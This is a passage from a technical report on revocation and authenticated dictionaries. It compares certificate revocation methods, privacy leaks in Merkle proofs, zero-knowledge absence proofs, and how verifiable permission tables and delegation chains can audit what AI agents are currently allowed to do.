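The verifier could fetch the proof itself, but it would then have to make a request for every decision. It could also remember the newest checkpoint it has seen and reject older ones, even if they are still within the allowed time window. If another agent has already presented the checkpoint stamped 12:05, the verifier immediately rejects the scheduling agent's older proof. Under this rule, honest agents will occasionally have to fetch a new proof and try again.

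Ten minutes is also a long time for software. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that an expiry time is a poor limit for fast agents, because the possible damage grows with the number of actions per second. An agent that makes one payment a second can make 600 in ten minutes. The paper proposes instead limiting the number of operations before the agent must renew its authority. With a limit of 20, the agent can make at most 20 payments on old authority, however fast it works. This requires the services to share one count, because if 30 services each count separately, the agent can still make 600 payments.

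### Between the check and the action

Even a current answer can become outdated before the service acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in AI agents that read something with one tool call and act on it with another. They hand-labelled 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. In 56 of them, a change between two calls could invalidate what the agent had read.

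In the messaging tasks, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds, because the language model has to interpret the first result before it makes the second call. When Lilienthal and Hong combined the two calls into one tool, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the users' requests helped much less, reducing the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The 56 tasks show where a harmful change is possible, not how often one occurs, but the results are good evidence that the problem should be fixed in the tools rather than the prompt.

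A change can still happen within 0.07 seconds. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that a change can always fall between a comparison and the write that follows it, so the two have to form one atomic step, with nothing else happening in between. It also says that this step has to test both that the agent's permission is still in force and, separately, that the thing it acts on has not changed since the agent received its authority. For example, the scheduling agent may still have permission to write to the calendar after somebody else has taken the free hour it found.

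A database can do this with a conditional write, such as "add the meeting if the permission is still at version 2 and the calendar at version 31". This is easy if one system holds both the permission and the calendar. If the company holds the permission and an outside service performs the action, the two need a joint transaction or a reservation. For example, the company could set aside 500 dollars for a payment, and the payment service could then spend only that sum. However, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) notes that authority already handed over through a reservation may remain valid after the source revokes it.

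The map can't replace such a step, because its newest epoch is always some minutes old. Suppose the limit of 800 dollars is a daily total, and the procurement agent asks two payment services for 500 dollars each at the same moment. Both receive a correct proof that the limit is 800, and both pay. Shorter epochs would not reliably prevent this, because each payment changes the amount that remains for the other. The services need one live total that both update.

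Whether a service needs live state therefore depends on the action. If it adds a meeting based on a ten-minute-old proof that turns out to be out of date, somebody can delete the meeting. It should check live state before it sends money or deletes data, or whenever the agent's own actions use up the permission. A live answer can't be proved the way a map lookup can, but the service can ask the company to sign the answer with the time and log position, then keep it and compare it with the next epoch.

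Revoking a permission also doesn't cancel actions already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) separates the question of who may continue from whether effects of the old authority can still arrive. If the procurement agent queued a payment order before losing its permission, an absence proof for that permission is correct even while the payment is waiting to go out, so the company also has to search the queue.

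### Lists, online answers and filters

Certificate authorities and credential issuers have simpler ways to publish revocations, and for many purposes these are good enough.

The oldest of these simpler methods is a signed list of every certificate an authority has revoked. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about three thousand active lists, totaling 300 MB, from the authorities that Firefox trusts. A browser would have to download them repeatedly to stay current, and no browser does this.

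In the second method, the browser asks the authority about one certificate at a time through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and receives a signed answer. The answer can be nearly live, but Mozilla found that the request delayed new connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. The request also reveals to the authority which site the user is about to visit. Authorities no longer have to offer the service, and some have announced that they will close theirs. In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the answer about its own certificate and sends it to visitors. Visitors then don't need to make the extra request, but the answer is older, and the holder of a revoked certificate can keep using the last good answer until that answer expires.

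Status lists shrink the signed list by giving every credential a position in a long string of bits, where 1 usually means revoked. W3C, the main standards body for the web, requires at least 131,072 positions (16 KB) in its *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024). If only a handful of credentials are revoked, ordinary compression reduces the list to a few hundred bytes.

The IETF's version is close to publication as a standard. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, compare its size with that of a compressed list of 128-bit identifiers, both without signatures and other overhead. For a million credentials:

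| Share revoked | Status list | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 10% | 67.6 KB | 1.5 MB |

An IETF status list has up to three time fields: the time of issue, the time after which nobody may rely on the list, and a period after which a client should look for a new one. Clients that count this period from download spread the load on the server, while clients that count it from the time of issue get newer data. Looker and colleagues let the client decide how old a list it will accept, so the client chooses an acceptance window as it would with a map.

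A status list, unlike an absence proof, cannot show that a permission never existed. Looker and colleagues recommend filling unused positions with the value for "valid", partly to hide how many credentials there are. A bit in the list is meaningful only together with a signed credential that refers to it. They also advise most issuers not to answer questions about past status, to protect privacy. A payment service that may have to justify a payment a year later must therefore keep its own copy of the list.

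CRLite, which desktop Firefox has used since version 137, compresses all revocations into a filter, a compact structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set but gives some false positives. Because public certificate logs list the certificates to be checked, Mozilla can find the false positives in advance and correct them in a second filter. The browser then checks each certificate locally, without telling anyone which site the user visits.

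With CRLite, Firefox downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and updates every 12 hours in between, averaging 300 kB a day. This covers all of the roughly four million revocations, while Chrome's 600 kB daily list covers about one percent of them. In mid-2024, an earlier version of CRLite needed about 18 MB for the filter and 800 kB for each daily update, according to *clubcards for the webpki* (2025). As the share of checks that use CRLite rose from 0 to 80 percent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

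The methods compare as follows, together with credentials that simply expire.

| Method | Size | Delay after a revocation | Whom the client trusts | A lie told to one client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed revocation list | 300 MB for all web authorities | Until the next download | The authority | Leaves a signed list with that client |
| Signed online answer | About 4 KB per certificate | Almost none if live, up to the answer's lifetime if stapled | The authority | Leaves a signed answer with that client |
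| Status list | 13.7 KB for a million credentials, 1% revoked | Up to the age of list the client accepts | The issuer of the list | Leaves a signed list with that client |
| CRLite | 300 kB a day | Usually up to 12 hours, plus the time to build the filter | The authorities and Mozilla | Leaves a filter that others can compare with public data |
| Short-lived credential | Nothing extra | Up to the credential's lifetime | The issuer | Leaves a signed credential with that client |
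| Log-derived map | About 1 kB in a table of a billion keys, plus the log proofs | Up to the acceptance window | Witnesses and whoever replays the log | Stays in a public log |

The simpler methods provide weaker evidence than the last column suggests. If the issuer gives the payment service a false list, the service holds a signed copy of it. But lists from 12:00 and 12:05 may legitimately differ, so proving that the issuer lied usually requires someone to save and compare two lists for the same moment. Looker and colleagues recommend, again for privacy, that clients delete a list once it has expired or they have a newer one. With a log-derived map, false information has to go into the public log unless the operator maintains a split view.

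### A sparse tree against conventional revocation

V'CER, the sparse-tree scheme of Koisser and colleagues, can be compared directly with these methods. Each device stores its own proof and 52 roots. The figures below are for a million devices and assume that the authority revokes about ten percent of the certificates a year and replaces each one the next day.

| Scheme | Storage per device | Daily update |
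|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | 3.6 MB | The whole list |
| CRLite, original design | 112.5 KB | Roughly 11 to 56 KB |
| Let's Revoke, a forerunner of status lists | 70 KB | 2 KB |
| Stapled online answer | 4 KB | 4 KB |
| V'CER | Less than 3 KB | 179 KB |

V'CER needs the least storage, but its daily update is larger than that of any other method except the full revocation list. Koisser and colleagues emphasise total traffic. They calculate that in a network of 100,000 devices, stapled answers would take 390 MB a day, compared with 18.4 KB for a single V'CER update. The comparison counts the update once, which is fair if a satellite broadcasts it to every device. If each device downloaded its own copy, the total would be 1.8 GB, more than four times the total for stapled answers.

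The tree's advantage is that a device can miss updates and recover with help from its neighbours. In a simulation of a million devices in which half missed each update, fewer than 5 percent of encounters were between two devices with outdated proofs. However, each simulated device met five random others every hour, and devices that always meet the same few neighbours would probably recover less often.

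Koisser and colleagues also ran the scheme on a satellite in orbit, which had contact with the ground fewer than six times a day, for less than ten minutes each time. Applying 20 updates took 4.5 seconds on the satellite. Checking one proof took 228 milliseconds, compared with about 4 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small hobby computer.

The authority regularly signs the current roots with a new timestamp, even when nothing has changed. If an attacker cuts a device off, its roots will eventually be too old and it will reject all certificates. The example uses a validity period of one day, so a revoked certificate could work for about a day on an isolated device. A shorter period reduces that time, but a device that is rarely in contact would then reject valid certificates too. With a ten-minute period, the satellite would reject every certificate for most of the day.

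V'CER does not protect against a dishonest authority, since every device trusts the authority's signature on the roots. Koisser and colleagues suggest that the authority could also log its individual changes, so outside observers could check them against the signed roots.

### Credentials that simply expire

The company could instead give each agent a credential that expires after five minutes. The manager revokes a permission by stopping the renewals. The calendar service checks one signature and one expiry time, and nobody has to run a map, replay a log or pay witnesses.

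Short-lived credentials are a strong alternative. A five-minute credential limits exposure more tightly than the map in the example, whose acceptance window can't be shorter than seven minutes. The credential also expires even if an attacker blocks the news of a revocation. If the calendar service accepts a proof for ten minutes, that proof is in effect a ten-minute credential with a more complicated signature. The service gains little from the added complexity if it trusts the company to decide who may use the calendar.

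Looker and colleagues mention that short-lived credentials burden the issuer. Five-minute credentials for 300 agents require one signature a second, which is trivial, but a million agents require more than 3,000 a second. The signing system also has to stay online with its key. A map needs one signature per epoch for any number of agents. Longer credential lifetimes reduce the load but increase the exposure, and an issuer that chooses several hours will probably want a revocation list as well.

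The stronger objection is that a credential does not rule out the existence of others. If the procurement agent has a credential for 800 dollars, there may still be another that allows 5,000. Someone who has stolen the issuer's key could renew a 5,000-dollar credential every five minutes and use it with only one payment service. The finance department would see only the proper credential, and the expiry time would never expose the other one. In an authenticated dictionary, the limit has a single value in each epoch, and the finance department can look it up.

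Agents also have no reason to present a credential that counts against them. If the company freezes an agent's spending or the agent has already promised its budget to somebody else, the payment service needs a record that the agent cannot withhold. An expiring credential is enough only if the issuer checks for such restrictions at every renewal and the service trusts the issuer to do so.

If the issuer published every credential in a log, anyone who read the log could see the hidden one. But somebody would have to read 86,400 entries a day for 300 agents, and a service would still need a map for proof that no other credential is in force. If a company's services already trust its issuer, short-lived credentials are the better way to decide whether an agent may act now. The map is worth the extra work when outsiders need to confirm that no other permission is in force under the keys they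 check, or that they see the same limits as everyone else.

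## What proofs and lookups reveal

Outsiders need proofs to check a company's permissions, but each proof contains hashes of entries they did not ask about. These hashes can reveal which keys exist, what their values are and when they change. Lookups also leak information, because whoever answers them learns who is interested in which key.

### What sibling hashes give away

After entry 5 of the company's log, the calendar service asks about key 0110 in the 4-bit sparse Merkle tree and receives the siblings n00 and n1 with the bitmap 0011. From the bitmap it learns that leaves 0100, 0101 and 0111 are empty, and that there is at least one value in leaves 0000 to 0011 and at least one in leaves 1000 to 1111.

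The service, which asked about a calendar, can also work out the procurement agent's spending limit. Suppose it knows that the limit has the key 1011 and guesses that this is the only entry in its half of the tree. It hashes a possible amount and combines the result with the default hashes E(0), E(1) and E(2). If this gives n1, the amount is right. Trying every whole-dollar amount up to 10,000 requires about 40,000 hashes, which take a fraction of a second, and shows that the limit is 800.

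In a large table, n1 would cover half of all keys, far too many to guess together. But in about 72 percent of absence proofs, the deepest non-default sibling covers exactly one key, so its hash depends on a single neighbour. A prefix tree makes guessing even easier, because an absence proof often contains the neighbour's full key and the hash of its value.

Proofs also reveal changes. If the calendar service had also requested a proof after entry 4, it would have received the same n00 but a different n1, and would know that something in the right half had changed between the two requests. Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh call this a tracing attack in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, an early version of the paper on the SEEMless messaging directory. In their example, Alice's position is 010 and Bob's is 011, so Alice's own proof contains Bob's leaf hash. She can see when Bob's encryption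 key changes by looking up only herself. If she has looked Bob up once, she also knows that the position is his.

People mostly change their encryption keys when they get a new device or learn that somebody has broken into the old one. An attacker who has broken into Bob's phone and sees that his key hasn't changed can conclude that Bob hasn't noticed the break-in.

### Placing keys with a secret

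Hashing the names spreads the keys evenly but doesn't hide them. Anyone who sees a leaf's position can hash likely names, such as "procurement-agent/limit", until one matches. Telephone numbers are no safer, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and one processor core taking a microsecond per hash can try them all in less than three hours.

A verifiable random function (VRF) prevents this by making the position depend on a secret number k that only the server knows. The server publishes g^k, where g generates a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. For a name x, it then takes these steps:

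1. It hashes x to a group element h.
2. It computes y = h^k, which gives the position of the leaf.
3. It picks a random number r and computes s = H(x, y, g^r, h^r) and t = r − s·k.
4. It sends y, s and t to the client along with the lookup proof.

The client computes h herself and checks that

s = H(x, y, g^t · (g^k)^s, h^t · y^s).

If the server used the right k, the terms with k cancel and leave g^r and h^r. The positions look random to anyone without k, so testing a guess requires asking the server, which can limit the number of queries or refuse to answer.

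The check must also ensure that each name has only one valid position. Otherwise the server could show a permission as present at one position and absent at another. The hash that produces s must therefore include y as an input. Chase and colleagues' printed formula leaves y out, so a server could compute s first and then choose a y that fits, which would give one name several valid positions.

### Hiding values and changes

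To hide the procurement limit, the server picks a random number z and stores the commitment H(800, z) in the leaf instead of the hash of 800. The calendar service can no longer find the limit by trying every amount, because it would have to guess z as well. The payment service, which is authorized to see the limit, receives 800 and z and recomputes the commitment. Collision resistance prevents the server from opening the same commitment to 2,000. The server must use a new z for each change, or a limit that returned to an earlier amount would produce the same commitment.

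CONIKS uses a VRF and commitments, but Malvai and colleagues note that it still leaks metadata through sibling hashes. Alice can trace Bob's changes without reading his name or encryption key, because his position in the tree stays the same. The server could give everyone a new position in each epoch, but it would have to recompute the VRF for every name and rebuild the whole tree.

SEEMless instead applies the VRF to the name and the version number together. Bob's new encryption key appears at an unrelated position, and his old leaf stays where it was. To an observer, the change looks like any other new entry.

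### How much leakage SEEMless permits

Chase and colleagues define privacy by comparing two situations. In one, a client submits updates to a real server, receives the commitment and update proof for each epoch, and looks up keys. In the other, the client deals with a simulator, a program with no direct access to the directory. The simulator receives only the output of a leakage function L for each epoch and the answer for each lookup, and must make up the commitments and proofs from these. (It may choose the public parameters, which lets it fake proofs that a real server could not.) If no client with realistic computing power can tell the two situations apart, the real proofs reveal nothing beyond the output of L and the answers.

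For CONIKS, L consists of the number of new names and the position of every key that changed. For SEEMless, it consists of two numbers per epoch: the number of existing keys that changed, and the total number of new names and marker entries. The server adds marker entries when a version number reaches a power of two.

In a small table, an observer can learn something from even these numbers. If the company's table has three keys and one changes at 12:05, the observer knows it is one of those three. Short epochs make this worse because each count covers fewer changes, and *SEEMless* reports delays of less than a minute, compared with an hour in earlier work. The server can hide the numbers by adding dummy entries. Padding every five-minute epoch to ten entries would produce 2,880 entries a day, most of them dummies.

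The answer to a lookup also includes the version number, so the payment service learns that the procurement limit has changed twice. The two numbers in L seem to miss one case. To prove that version 2 is current, the server shows that it is absent from the tree of expired versions, which reveals the position it will have there once it expires. Later update proofs list the positions of new entries, and anyone may read them as an auditor. A client who has looked up the limit once can therefore learn when it next changes, even if the server no longer answers her lookups.

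### What the server still learns

None of these measures hides anything from the server. It stores all names and values, holds the VRF's secret key, and sees each lookup.

| Party | Which keys exist | Their values | When they change | Who looks them up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | All | All | All changes | Everyone who asks it |
| Client | The keys it asks about | The values of those keys | Version numbers of those keys | Nothing |
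| Auditor | Only how many | None | Only how many per epoch | Nothing |

Clients have to trust the server to refuse unauthorised lookups. According to Malvai and colleagues, the server cannot prove cryptographically that it did. If k leaks, outsiders can again guess names on their own computers, though some directories designed after SEEMless can recover from such a leak.

The last column matters most for personal credentials. If a hotel asks the issuer whether a guest's credential is still valid, the issuer learns where the guest is staying. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials* lists this as one way revocation can make people traceable.

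A holder who downloads the whole status list doesn't reveal which credential they are checking, but a large list takes time and storage. A holder can also download part of the list. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) describes a registry of 2 million entries from which a digital wallet downloads about 125 kB. The server can then narrow the credential down to a quarter of the registry, but the verifier learns no more than it would if the wallet had downloaded the whole list.

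### Proving absence without showing the position

With an ordinary status list, the verifier still learns the credential's position. A hotel and a car rental company that both see position 0110 can compare records and conclude they served the same person.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the leaf's position. Suppose the tree contains only revoked credentials, so an empty leaf means the credential is still valid. The holder of credential 0110 hashes from the empty leaf to the root on her own device and proves that she did so correctly, without revealing the sibling hashes or the left and right turns.

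That alone would not stop a holder whose credential has been revoked, because she could use any other empty leaf. She therefore has to prove three things about one hidden identifier:

- The issuer signed a credential with this identifier.
- The identifier determines the position.
- The leaf at that position is empty under the root that the verifier chose.

The holder must also get the data for her proof without revealing who she is. *CRSet* (2025) discusses an accumulator-based scheme whose proofs need a very large file with one prime number for each credential. *CRSet* notes that the issuer usually hosts this file on its own web server, so it can track who fetches it.

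### ShadowPath

*ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of proof over both a sparse Merkle tree and a Verkle tree. Each tree has 2^50 positions, and an issuer may assign up to a million of them. A credential's hidden identifier determines both its position and a fingerprint. The position stays empty until the issuer revokes the credential and stores the fingerprint there.

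The verifier chooses the epoch and its root and sends a fresh challenge. The holder picks a random number and hashes it with the hidden identifier, the challenge and the epoch to get a session value. The proofs about the credential and its status must both use this session value, so she cannot borrow somebody else's status proof. The session value is different each time, so two verifiers cannot use it to recognise her.

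The sparse tree has 50 levels and uses Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge circuits. The Verkle tree has 1,024 children per node and needs only five levels. Herbke and colleagues ran each test 30 times on an Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory, using two kinds of SNARK called Groth16 and PLONK. The medians were:

| Tree and proof system | Producing a proof | Verifying it | Proof size |
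|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Merkle tree, Groth16 | 0.37 s | 3.70 ms | 388 bytes |
| Verkle tree, Groth16 | 2.11 s | 7.55 ms | 484 bytes |
| Verkle tree, PLONK | 25.6 s | 9.60 ms | 1,352 bytes |

The Verkle tree's shorter path doesn't make its circuit smaller. The circuit has 74,649 constraints, compared with 15,303 for the sparse tree, so each of the Verkle tree's five levels takes about as many constraints as the sparse tree's entire path. Combining the five openings into one might change the result, but Herbke and colleagues did not try this. The Verkle tree also needs a trusted setup in addition to the one for Groth16.

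With Groth16, the Verkle proof took 3.1 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro and 2.9 seconds on a Galaxy S25, which is fast enough for a hotel desk but too slow for a ticket gate. The phone tests did not include the sparse tree. If the desktop ratio between the two holds on phones, a sparse tree proof would take about half a second.

The download is a bigger obstacle, because a holder who asked the server for only her own path would reveal her position, so she fetches the state of the whole tree. With 100,000 revoked credentials, the download is 94 MB for the Verkle tree, or 38 MB compressed. A status list for a million credentials with the same number revoked is 67.6 KB. Later updates are small, at about 1.4 kB for five changes, but a holder who loses her data has to start again. With 10,000 revocations, rebuilding took 23 seconds for the sparse tree and seven minutes for the Verkle tree.

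Much of this download consists of inner nodes, which the holder could compute herself. The root of a sparse Merkle tree depends only on its current contents, so a list of revoked positions and fingerprints would be enough. Even with 32-byte fingerprints, 100,000 entries would take less than 4 MB, though her device would have to do more hashing.

The privacy guarantee does not hold if the issuer and a verifier work together. The issuer knows every identifier, and everything else that goes into the session value is public. If a hotel gives the issuer a guest's session value, the issuer can try up to a million identifiers and find hers within seconds. Network observers can also see when she downloads an update, which may reveal the time of a presentation if she downloads it just beforehand. The guarantee also assumes that the issuer publishes correct roots and shows everyone the same ones. Herbke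 and colleagues suggest publishing the roots in a transparency log, but have not tested this.

A verifier such as a landlord may need to keep checking a credential after the holder first presents it. In *zkRevoke*, the holder chooses how long the verifier can keep checking, and the verifier cannot trace the credential's status after that period. On the same computer, its proofs were smaller and faster than ShadowPath's, but they prove a different statement, about tokens on a public list of revocations.

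### Monitors cannot judge what they cannot read

An auditor can check that the server only added entries even when names and values are hidden, because she needs only positions and commitments. A monitor usually can't do her job without seeing names and values. The finance department can still check the procurement limit, because the server gives it the amount and z. But the security team can no longer find a grant to an unknown agent by reading the log, because the grant appears only as a commitment at a random-looking position.

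The company could give the security team the VRF's secret key and all the openings. This works for an internal team but not for the public, since anyone with that information can read the entire table. Outsiders who replay the log can apply only simple rules, such as copying a commitment from the log to the map. They can't subtract 1,200 dollars from an amount when they have only its hash.

The security team can still compare the number of changes with the number it approved. But dummy entries are meant to hide the number of real changes, so a company that adds them has to let the team tell the two apart for this check to work.

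Zero-knowledge proofs can establish fixed properties of hidden values. Malvai and colleagues mention proofs of liabilities, which can show the sum of all customers' balances without revealing each one. The company could similarly prove that no spending limit exceeds 10,000 dollars, but not that 800 was the amount the manager wanted.

### Deleting data from a structure that keeps everything

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to demand that an organisation erase their personal data. A directory that keeps every version can't simply remove a leaf, because auditors would reject the update.

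The server can instead delete the value and the random number z but leave the commitment in the tree. Nobody can then recover the value by guessing, and all other proofs remain valid. If the leaf contained a plain hash, anyone could still recover a guessable value.

However, the server can still use k to compute a name's position and show that the person had an entry. To break that link, it would have to move the remaining entries to positions computed from a new secret and destroy k. Whether a commitment that nobody can open counts as erased is a legal question.

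Some designs remove old leaves. Parakeet and OPTIKS support deletion and account transfer, and Malvai and colleagues report that both discuss changing the security definition to allow old data to be deleted. Removal can destroy the evidence of a false key before the account's owner returns, as can the maximum lifetime that McMillion and Linker allow for log entries.

In a log-derived map, the input log also keeps every name and amount permanently. If the company expects deletion requests, it should write only positions and commitments to the log from the first entry. The company also cannot erase the values and openings that clients have already saved.

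## Auditing an AI agent's current permissions and commitments

Outsiders consult a company's permission table to decide whether to deal with one of its agents. A payment service needs to check whether the procurement agent may currently spend a given sum, a calendar service whether the manager has revoked the scheduling agent's permission, and a supplier whether an agent has already pledged its budget to somebody else. Each answer depends on the latest event affecting one permission or budget, which is much faster to look up in a dictionary than to find in a log.

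| Question | With a log | With an authenticated dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Does this agent hold this permission now? | Read back to the latest entry about it | One lookup |
| Has anybody revoked it? | Read everything since the grant | One lookup, if a revocation leaves a row |
| Has the agent already pledged this budget? | If it hasn't, read the whole log | One absence proof |
| Did the agent hold the permission at noon yesterday? | Read back from that point | One lookup under yesterday's root, if the server kept that tree |
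| What else may this agent do? | Read the whole log | One lookup for every permission it might have |
| Who else may spend from this budget? | Read the whole log | One lookup for every agent that might |

If the company deletes the row of a revoked permission, a client can't distinguish that permission from one that never existed. The calendar service refuses the meeting either way, but an auditor investigating last week's meetings needs to know which it was. Recording "none" as a new version, instead of deleting the row, lets her tell the difference. The last two questions can be answered efficiently only if the company chose its keys with them in mind.

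### What agent registries prove today

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties each agent to an internet domain name. A registration authority checks who controls the domain, issues the agent's certificates, and writes every registration and revocation to an append-only log. GoDaddy, a domain registrar, reports that it has built a production registry of this kind on a Merkle-tree log.

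A client can verify that an agent's registration is in the log, even offline if the agent supplies a stored receipt. But the registration is still provable after the authority revokes it, like entry 2 of the company's log. The log's interface also returns an agent's history, but inclusion and consistency proofs cannot show that the operator has included every entry. A verifiable index over the log would commit the operator to a full list of each agent's entries, if somebody rebuilt the index to check it.

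Other registries rely on signatures and on trust in the operator. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches and describes verification through signed metadata and credentials. A signature shows who issued a description, but not whether it is the latest one. *AgentHub* (2025) stores each version of an agent's description under its hash, which exposes any alteration. The hash does not cover the agent's status, which the registry can change. In *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), one organisation runs the registry, and clients check an online service for revocations and refuse the agent if they can't reach the service.

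No agent registry appears to use an authenticated dictionary yet. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related structure for a user's conversations with a language model. A single Merkle root, signed by both the user and the server, commits to the current state of all the conversations. When the user deletes a conversation, a deletion marker replaces its leaf. The security data adds 0.9 percent to storage in a configuration with 21 KB of text.

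### Choosing the keys

A key such as "procurement-agent/spend/office-budget" combines the agent, the action and the resource, so each permission has its own row. A payment service then receives only the row it requests, and two managers can change different permissions of the same agent without coordinating. But the service can't find out what else the agent may do without guessing the other keys. If the company keeps one row per agent, any client can see all of an agent's permissions with a single lookup. A compromise is to keep the separate permission rows and add one row per agent listing its permission keys. Auditors would then have to check that this list changes whenever the company adds or removes a permission.

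The company also has to decide what counts as the same agent. The Agent Name Service includes a version number in each agent's name and requires a new registration for every change to the software. If the permission table uses these names, an updated agent has no rows until the manager grants its permissions again, which is inconvenient but safe. If the table leaves out the version, the permissions carry over to software that the manager may never have examined. Courtney and colleagues warn that a supplier could pass a security audit and then quietly change the model behind its agent.

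### Filling in and signing a row

A spending limit alone rarely describes what an agent may do. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, who run the company ChainIT, list the fields of a record of delegated authority in their payment system. For the procurement agent, such a row might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who granted the authority, and under which rules | The manager, under version 7 of the spending policy |
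| Agent | The procurement agent |
| Purpose and type of transaction | Purchases of office supplies |
| Permitted counterparties | Suppliers on the approved list |
| Limits | 800 dollars per payment, 5,000 a month |
| Period | 1 October to 31 December |
| When a person must approve | First payment to any supplier |
| May the agent delegate? | No |
| What ends the authority early | The manager leaves the department |

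A valid proof of this row does not show that the authority is still in force. If the manager left the department yesterday and nobody has updated the table, the row is genuine but the authority has ended. Blackburn and colleagues therefore treat the record as evidence that the authority was granted, and check again that it is still valid when somebody relies on it. The monthly limit also needs a running total kept outside the table.

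Some rules concern several rows at once. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets someone either read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. Each permission would pass its own lookup, so a client who checks only one row can't notice the forbidden combination. In a log-derived map, the rule that builds the table can reject the second grant, and anyone who replays the log can confirm that it did.

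The manager signs each row, which makes read-write consistency possible here. The agent must not have access to her signing key, or it could raise its own limit with a valid signature.

### The two meanings of a missing row

In a table of grants, a missing row means "not allowed". In a table of revocations, it means "still allowed", provided that the agent also has a valid credential. The ShadowPath registry of Herbke and colleagues is a table of revocations, where an empty position shows that a credential is still good. The two kinds of table respond differently to the same mistakes:

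| What goes wrong | Table of grants | Table of revocations |
|---|---|---|
| The server loses a row | An agent cannot do its work | A revoked agent can work again |
| A client looks up a misspelled name | It refuses a permitted action | It misses a revocation |
| A software update gives the agent a new name | The agent has no permissions | The agent has no revocations |
| A revocation never reaches the server | The old grant remains | The agent remains allowed |

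The first three mistakes are safe in a table of grants and are usually noticed quickly, because someone complains when an agent stops working. In a table of revocations, they benefit the agent that should have lost its access, so nobody has a reason to complain. A lost revocation is equally dangerous in both tables. Only the manager can detect it, by looking up the row after the next epoch.

*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025), a proposal for identity systems, uses a table of each kind. A coordinator publishes the root of a Merkle tree that contains every accepted participant's commitment, and the root of a sparse Merkle tree that holds a revocation flag for each commitment. Participants must prove that their commitment is in the first tree and that its flag in the second is "false". Someone who was never accepted fails the first test. But if the coordinator forgets to set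 a flag, the revoked participant passes both, so the first tree does not reduce the risk in the second. The two roots must also come from the same moment. Otherwise a participant could combine today's accepted list with yesterday's revocations and escape any revocation made since.

A proof that a key is absent can also show that a value hasn't changed. *Speranza* (2023), a design for signing software, describes two dictionaries that record who may sign each package. The first holds the original rule for every package, and the second holds the rules that have changed. For a package whose rule has never changed, the client needs the original rule and a proof that the second dictionary has no row for the package. If the server dropped a row from the second dictionary, clients would accept the former signer again. Clients can guard against this by replaying the updates themselves. *Speranza*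 estimates that replaying a year of updates takes about one second and 80 MiB.

The company is safest if it writes "none" in the row of a revoked permission and its services act only when a row expressly allows the action. The services then refuse the action if the row is missing for any reason.

### Permissions that agents pass on

A row for the procurement agent does not show what happens to the agents it authorised. Suppose the manager authorises the procurement and finance agents, and both authorise a shared ordering agent. The ordering agent then authorises a shipping agent at a delivery firm. If the procurement agent withdraws its delegation, the ordering agent should keep working because the finance agent still authorises it.

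Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose authority in such cases. Let G be the network of delegations, and let reach(G) be the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, here the manager, by at least one chain of valid delegations. If somebody withdraws the delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

that is, those who had a chain before and have none afterwards. Two simpler methods get this wrong. One cancels the delegate and everybody below it. The other does the same but stops at the company's boundary.

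| Withdrawn delegation | Who should lose authority | Cancelling everybody below | Stopping at the company's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement to ordering | Nobody | Ordering and shipping | Ordering |
| Procurement to ordering and finance to ordering, together | Ordering and shipping | Ordering and shipping | Ordering |

Withdrawals made together also have to be evaluated together. Removing only one of the two delegations to the ordering agent affects no agents, so a system that evaluates each removal separately and adds up the effects would leave both agents active. In random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals.

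Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of agent workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single delegations. Cancelling everybody below gave the right result in 35.7 percent of cases. Stopping at the company's boundary was right in 49 percent, and missed somebody in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a boundary. VERA's rule was right every time, but only because the same rule defines the right result. The runs consist of 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times, so only 98 of the 1,960 withdrawals are distinct. The results show that the simpler methods fail in realistic workflows, but are weak evidence of how often.

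VERA has companies sign each delegation and records revocations in a hash-chained log, without using an authenticated dictionary. The log lets a client who has seen one checkpoint detect a later rollback. Delayed updates and companies that sign conflicting evidence are outside VERA's scope.

A dictionary could hold the same delegations, with one signed row for each, keyed by delegator, delegate and permission. To prove that the shipping agent has authority, the server proves one row for each link in a chain from the manager down. For three links in a table of a billion keys, the proofs total about 3 kB. *NostrAgent* (2026), which publishes signed delegations through a network of relays, has verifiers follow the chain in a similar way and stop if they meet a revoked ancestor. Besides a complete chain, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires that the person at the top holds the permission and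 that the action falls within the scope of the current session.

Proving that the shipping agent has lost its authority takes more work, because the server has to rule out every possible chain. It needs a complete list of everyone who has delegated to the shipping agent, then the same list for each of them, until every chain ends in a withdrawn delegation. In VERA, each agent's organisation signs such a list. In a dictionary, the list could be a row under the agent's name, and value binding would stop the server from showing two clients different lists under the same root.

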